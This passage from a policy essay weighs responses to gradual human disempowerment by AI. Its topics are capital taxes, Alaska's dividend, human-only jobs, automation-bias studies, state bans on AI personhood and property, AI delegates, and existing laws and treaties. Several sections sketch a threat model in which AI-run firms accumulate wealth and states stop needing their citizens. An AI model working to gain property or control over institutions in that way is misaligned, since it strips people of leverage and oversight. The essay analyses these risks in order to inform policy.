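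Albrecht argues that even a perfectly enforced global tax on capital income could hurt workers, because savers can avoid it by saving less. Suppose savers invest only if they earn 5% after tax, output is the square root of the capital stock, and workers and owners each receive half of output. When the government taxes capital income, savers let the capital stock shrink until it is scarce enough to earn them 5% again, which lowers output and therefore the amount workers receive.

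| Tax on capital's income | Capital | Output | Wages | Tax revenue | Wages plus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 20% | 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |

Workers end up worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue.

This objection is strong while machines still make workers more productive, but weaker in an economy like Restrepo's, where wages don't depend on the amount of compute. A tax on capital would then slow growth without reducing wages. If capital earns 10% and its owners reinvest half, it grows by 5% a year, and a 20% tax cuts this to 4%. After a century the economy is about 62% smaller than it would have been, but people without property receive a fifth of capital's income instead of nothing. The best time for a heavy capital tax may therefore be after full automation, but its supporters may have the least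 leverage then.

Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, but it would let ownership keep concentrating. Land can't move abroad, but land and other natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, so a tax on them could not raise more than that.

### Taxing AI and sharing its profits

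Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, partly to subsidise human work in important sectors. A tax office would have to decide how much revenue comes from AI, which is hard when a firm uses both people and AI on the same contract.

The subsidy would also have to grow as AI got cheaper. If a caseworker costs $60,000 a year and an equally good AI system costs $40,000, a $20,000 subsidy makes the two cost an employer the same. If the system's cost falls to $1,000, the subsidy has to be $59,000, and the state is paying nearly the whole wage. The caseworker would have a job but little more leverage than someone on a basic income, unless the law also required a person to do the work.

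A public wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a whole population, is less vulnerable to international competition. It can buy shares in foreign companies, as Norway's does, so its income doesn't depend on keeping factories at home, and it doesn't drive capital away. But if officials choose the investments and vote the shares, the fund adds economic power to their political power. People gain leverage only if they can control those officials or have a right to the money that officials can't easily take away.

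### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has tested such a right since 1982, when it began paying residents a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether this money made people stop working by comparing Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mix of states whose employment rate had matched Alaska's before the dividend. The dividend had no effect on employment, though it raised the share of people working part time by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less while recipients' local spending created jobs for others.

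This is good evidence that a small payment doesn't make large numbers of people stop working, but weaker evidence about a basic income large enough to live on. And if machines did all the work, extra spending in local shops would not create jobs for people.

The dividend has been less secure than the fund. In 2016, after oil prices fell sharply, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled that the legislature doesn't have to follow the dividend formula in state law, according to the Office of the Alaska Governor's *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation*. In 2018 the state also began paying for ordinary government from the fund. Lawmakers have argued over the dividend every year since the veto. It reached $3,280 in 2022, according to the Juneau Empire. In 2026 the legislature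 set it at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

Alaska's Permanent Fund grew to $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 per resident. It transferred $3.8 billion to the state, about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Payments to residents equal just under a fifth of that transfer. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, which has survived, but not the dividend.

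Alaskans could vote throughout, and nearly every voter received the money. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature refused to pay that much. The dividend lost out to schools, roads and low taxes, which many of the same voters also wanted. The cut is therefore weak evidence about how a government with no use for its citizens would treat them, though it is stronger evidence that popularity alone doesn't protect a yearly payment in a bad year.

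Dunleavy has since proposed writing a revised formula into the constitution, which would make the dividend harder to cut. Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, wanted to replace the dividend with a single payment of $10,000, according to KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026). An article in the Juneau Independent defends this plan on the grounds that all the fund's available earnings could then go to public services. At 5% interest, $10,000 yields $500 a year, half of the 2026 dividend. Alaskans born after the payment would get nothing. Japan's government made a similar exchange with the samurai when it replaced their stipends with bonds.

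### Jobs that only people may do

Laws can preserve human leverage more directly by requiring a person to do a job. A Delaware law of April 2026 bars AI agents from being licensed as nurses or doctors, according to Morrison Foerster. Utah Public Radio's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported in December that a California legislator wants to stop AI from being used to write state laws. California already requires health insurers to have a qualified clinician make the decision when they refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

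A rule like Delaware's preserves nurses' leverage over hospitals, but it also makes care more expensive, so patients may turn to an AI service in a state without such a rule. These rules are most likely to last where people can't go elsewhere, as in courts, policing and public benefits.

Under many of these laws, people check a machine's decision instead of making their own. The evidence on such checks is mostly discouraging. In 2014, Polish employment offices introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna, using a system that flagged claims for refusal, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete.

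A low rate of overruling could mean that the software was usually right. To account for this, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) included deliberate errors in the advice they tested in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with what appeared to be AI advice. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the advice was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% correctly with right advice and 20% with wrong advice.

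People are sometimes much better at rejecting wrong algorithmic advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had information from the caller and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score. Judges in Kentucky also resisted risk scores, but for less admirable reasons. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that after a 2011 law made judges consider a score before setting bail, they changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits.

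These cases suggest that reviewers need their own information, enough time and the confidence to disagree. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them. The policies can make a bad system look safe and shift blame from the agency that bought it to the clerk who approved its output. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

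A law that requires a human signature gives even careless reviewers some leverage, because they could all refuse to sign. But if the job takes a second and no special knowledge, the employer can quickly replace them. Requiring real review protects people's leverage better because it keeps their skills scarce.

### Barring AI from owning property

The law could also stop AI systems from building up wealth of their own by denying them legal personhood. This is the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as owning property and answering for damage in court. Both people and companies have it. By late 2026, at least four US states had laws against granting it to AI.

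| State | What the law or bill would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, and also to animals and objects | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies personhood to AI | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of a natural person | Passed in 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies personhood to AI | Passed the House 94 to 2, then apparently stalled |
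| Ohio | Also bars AI from owning property or leading a business | In a House committee in spring 2026 |
| Kentucky | Also stops people using AI as a shield against criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a review of bills on AI's legal status in twelve states, finds that supporters mainly cite religious beliefs, accountability for harm and child safety. Few seem to have gradual disempowerment in mind, but Ohio's bill would directly address a scenario where AI-run firms reinvest their profits without enriching any human owner. The bill would also prohibit AI from marrying (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

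In Delaware, by contrast, a state committee proposed a testing ground in June 2026 for "artificial intelligence companies" run entirely by AI agents, Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported. At the agent's direction, such a company could hold and sell property, take on obligations, and sue or be sued, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. The proposal's backers argued in Fortune (2026) that a ban would fail, and that a legal identity would make an AI system's conduct visible and give people it harms someone to sue.

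That last benefit could be small. The economist Claudio Zucca points out that AI-run entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business into many entities with few assets each (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). If a firm with $5 million became 100 entities with $50,000 each, a person harmed by one of them could still sue, but could recover at most $50,000 instead of up to $5 million. Many entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

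A ban on AI personhood in one state doesn't protect its people very well if AI-run companies can register in Delaware and do business everywhere. Such a ban also doesn't prevent AI from controlling an ordinary company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law may already allow someone to set up a company, bind it to follow a computer's decisions, and then leave. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) therefore recommends requiring that people control AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that their decisions be readable in court. These requirements are more useful than a ban on personhood alone, but the person in control could still end up signing whatever the system proposes.

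These bans could also be unjust if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that they close the question permanently. This overstates the problem, because a legislature can repeal a ban but might find it very hard to take property back from AI systems that had become rich. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues more carefully that personhood might encourage AI systems to behave safely or might help them accumulate power, and that legislators should not commit themselves yet. A ban on AI systems owning property would address much of this concern if it expired unless legislators renewed it.

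### AI delegates, faster democracy and resilience

Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI need to be combined with stronger ways for people to exercise influence. One is an AI delegate, a system that represents one person and can work as fast as the institutions it deals with. A tenant's delegate might read a proposed housing law, work out how it would affect her rent, and respond to the government's consultation the same evening.

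AI delegates would help people use the leverage they have, but would not give them much more. A union negotiator wins a pay rise because the members can strike, and even a cleverer negotiator would win very little without them. A tenant's delegate would also have to negotiate with the landlord's delegate. Each delegate also needs an honest provider, so users might come to depend on an AI company instead of on politicians.

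Faster democratic procedures could help officials act before a decision becomes hard to reverse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that read the opinions of people in small groups and drafted a statement for each group to endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time. Such a system could let far more people deliberate at once, but whoever trains it gains some influence over what they agree on. Kulveit and colleagues add that direct democracy might make a state easier to influence through culture.

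Forecasting could give voters earlier warning. In a conditional prediction market, people might bet on whether wages will rise by 2035 if parliament passes a law, and get their money back if the law fails. In a second market, they would bet on whether wages will rise if the law fails, and get their money back if it passes. If a contract that pays $1 when wages rise costs 60 cents in the first market and 45 cents in the second, traders think wages are more likely to rise with the law than without it. They may not think the law itself would raise wages, since parliament might be more likely to pass it in a good economy. People could also ignore the forecast.

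Sahoo proposes the most detailed rules for AI's influence on culture. Citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority communities, would set binding priorities for each type of cultural AI, such as companions. Companies would need permission before launching a new type. They would have to share licensing revenue with human creators and could not design companions that exploit people's need for friendship to keep them talking. An international body would recognise approved systems across borders, so that companies that complied would gain access to a larger market.

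Choosing citizens by lot for the assemblies reduces the danger that ministers will use these rules to control what people read. But the assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, so requiring permission in advance could delay harmless new products by 18 months. AI would also have influenced the members' values before they met, though much less if the assemblies began soon.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge governments to reform institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

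A benefits office that keeps enough trained staff to work without its AI system is more resilient, and its staff keep their leverage. Such measures need no treaty and would be useful even if gradual disempowerment never happened. But resilience usually means recovering from shocks, and people can lose influence between shocks even if society recovers from each one. Resilience measures would help most if governments tested whether people could still change what an institution does, as well as whether it could keep running.

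### What existing law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar duties for large developers and gives them 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover a government that gradually stopped needing its citizens over twenty years.

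Two parts of SB 53 are more relevant. It protects employees who report dangers, which preserves some of their leverage over AI companies. It also began planning for a public computing cluster, which could make researchers less dependent on those companies if it is built.

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. For "high-risk" uses, including hiring, public benefits, policing and courts, it requires oversight by people who understand the system and can overrule it, and it mentions the tendency to trust machines too much. But in July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also assesses each system separately, so a thousand employers could each comply while together they stopped hiring young people. Its ban on harmful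 manipulation, which already applies, could cover a deceptive AI companion but not a general shift towards culture made by machines.

None of the three laws preserves people's income, limits what AI may own, or requires a state to keep relying on its citizens.

### Agreements between states

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such a framework could address the pressure on each country to automate because its rivals are doing so. Kulveit and colleagues warn that without agreement, the countries whose people have the least influence might end up with the most powerful economies.

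Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. This gave most countries a good reason to join. An AI agreement could similarly close members' markets to firms that broke its rules. This would work only while outsiders needed those markets, and an automated economy that supplied itself might not need them, so the threat is likely to be stronger now than later.

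Some proposals would slow or limit AI itself. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, according to Barrett's (2026) *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limits only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

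Slowing AI protects every form of leverage people have, because they remain necessary for longer. But both proposals concern systems far more capable than people, and an employer could replace a caseworker with a less capable system. A limit low enough to keep most people necessary would mean giving up much more, including better medicine and cheaper goods, so countries and firms would have a stronger reason to break it. Enforcing it would also require giving inspectors a great deal of power over computing.

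| Proposal | Leverage it protects | Who must enforce it | If others refuse | Where the problem may move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global capital tax | Ownership, if the state shares out capital | Nearly all large states | Capital leaves | To the state that collects it |
| Public wealth fund | A claim on profits | One state | Survives well | To the fund's managers |
| Basic income | Very little | One state, every year | Depends on its tax base | To politics |
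| Human-only jobs | Work and consent | Regulators and courts | Survives where customers can't leave | To reviewers who only sign |
| Ban on AI property | Human ownership | Courts in every state | Firms register elsewhere | To human figureheads |
| AI delegates | Use of existing rights | AI providers and regulators | Survives well | To the delegates' providers |
| Limits on AI development | All forms | Rival states and AI companies | Fails unless inspectors can detect cheating | To the inspectors |

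### Could these policies wait?

Davidson's argument that people can deal with problems as they appear also applies to policy. Nobody knows which jobs AI will replace or how quickly, and a law based on a wrong guess can do lasting damage. Albrecht points out that ordinary policies such as wage subsidies and education would keep working during a long transition, because people would still earn wages. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions change slowly, governments may have years to learn from problems as they appear.

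CBS News reports the opposite view, that the time to prepare is now. By the time people see that they need a policy, they may no longer be able to demand it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope, but added that people often see a problem develop and are unable to stop it. His example was companies that become more bureaucratic as they age, even though everyone inside can see it happening.

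The disagreement turns on how fast the chance of success falls. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case it would cost society 500. A policy costs 10 and has a 60% chance of working if the government adopts it now. Acting now has an expected cost of

10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 500 = 50.

If the government waits until it knows whether the danger is real, it pays for the policy only if necessary. With a chance *p* of success by then, the expected cost is

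0.2 × (10 + (1 − *p*) × 500).

This is 42 if *p* is still 60% and 77 if *p* has fallen to 25%. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as *p* stays above 52%.

Some policies may be safer to delay than others. A parliament can raise a basic income in 2040 if voters can still demand it, and by then it will know much better how much people need. It would be far harder to rebuild a human police force after replacing it with machines, or to take shares back from owners who had come to control the parliament's revenue.
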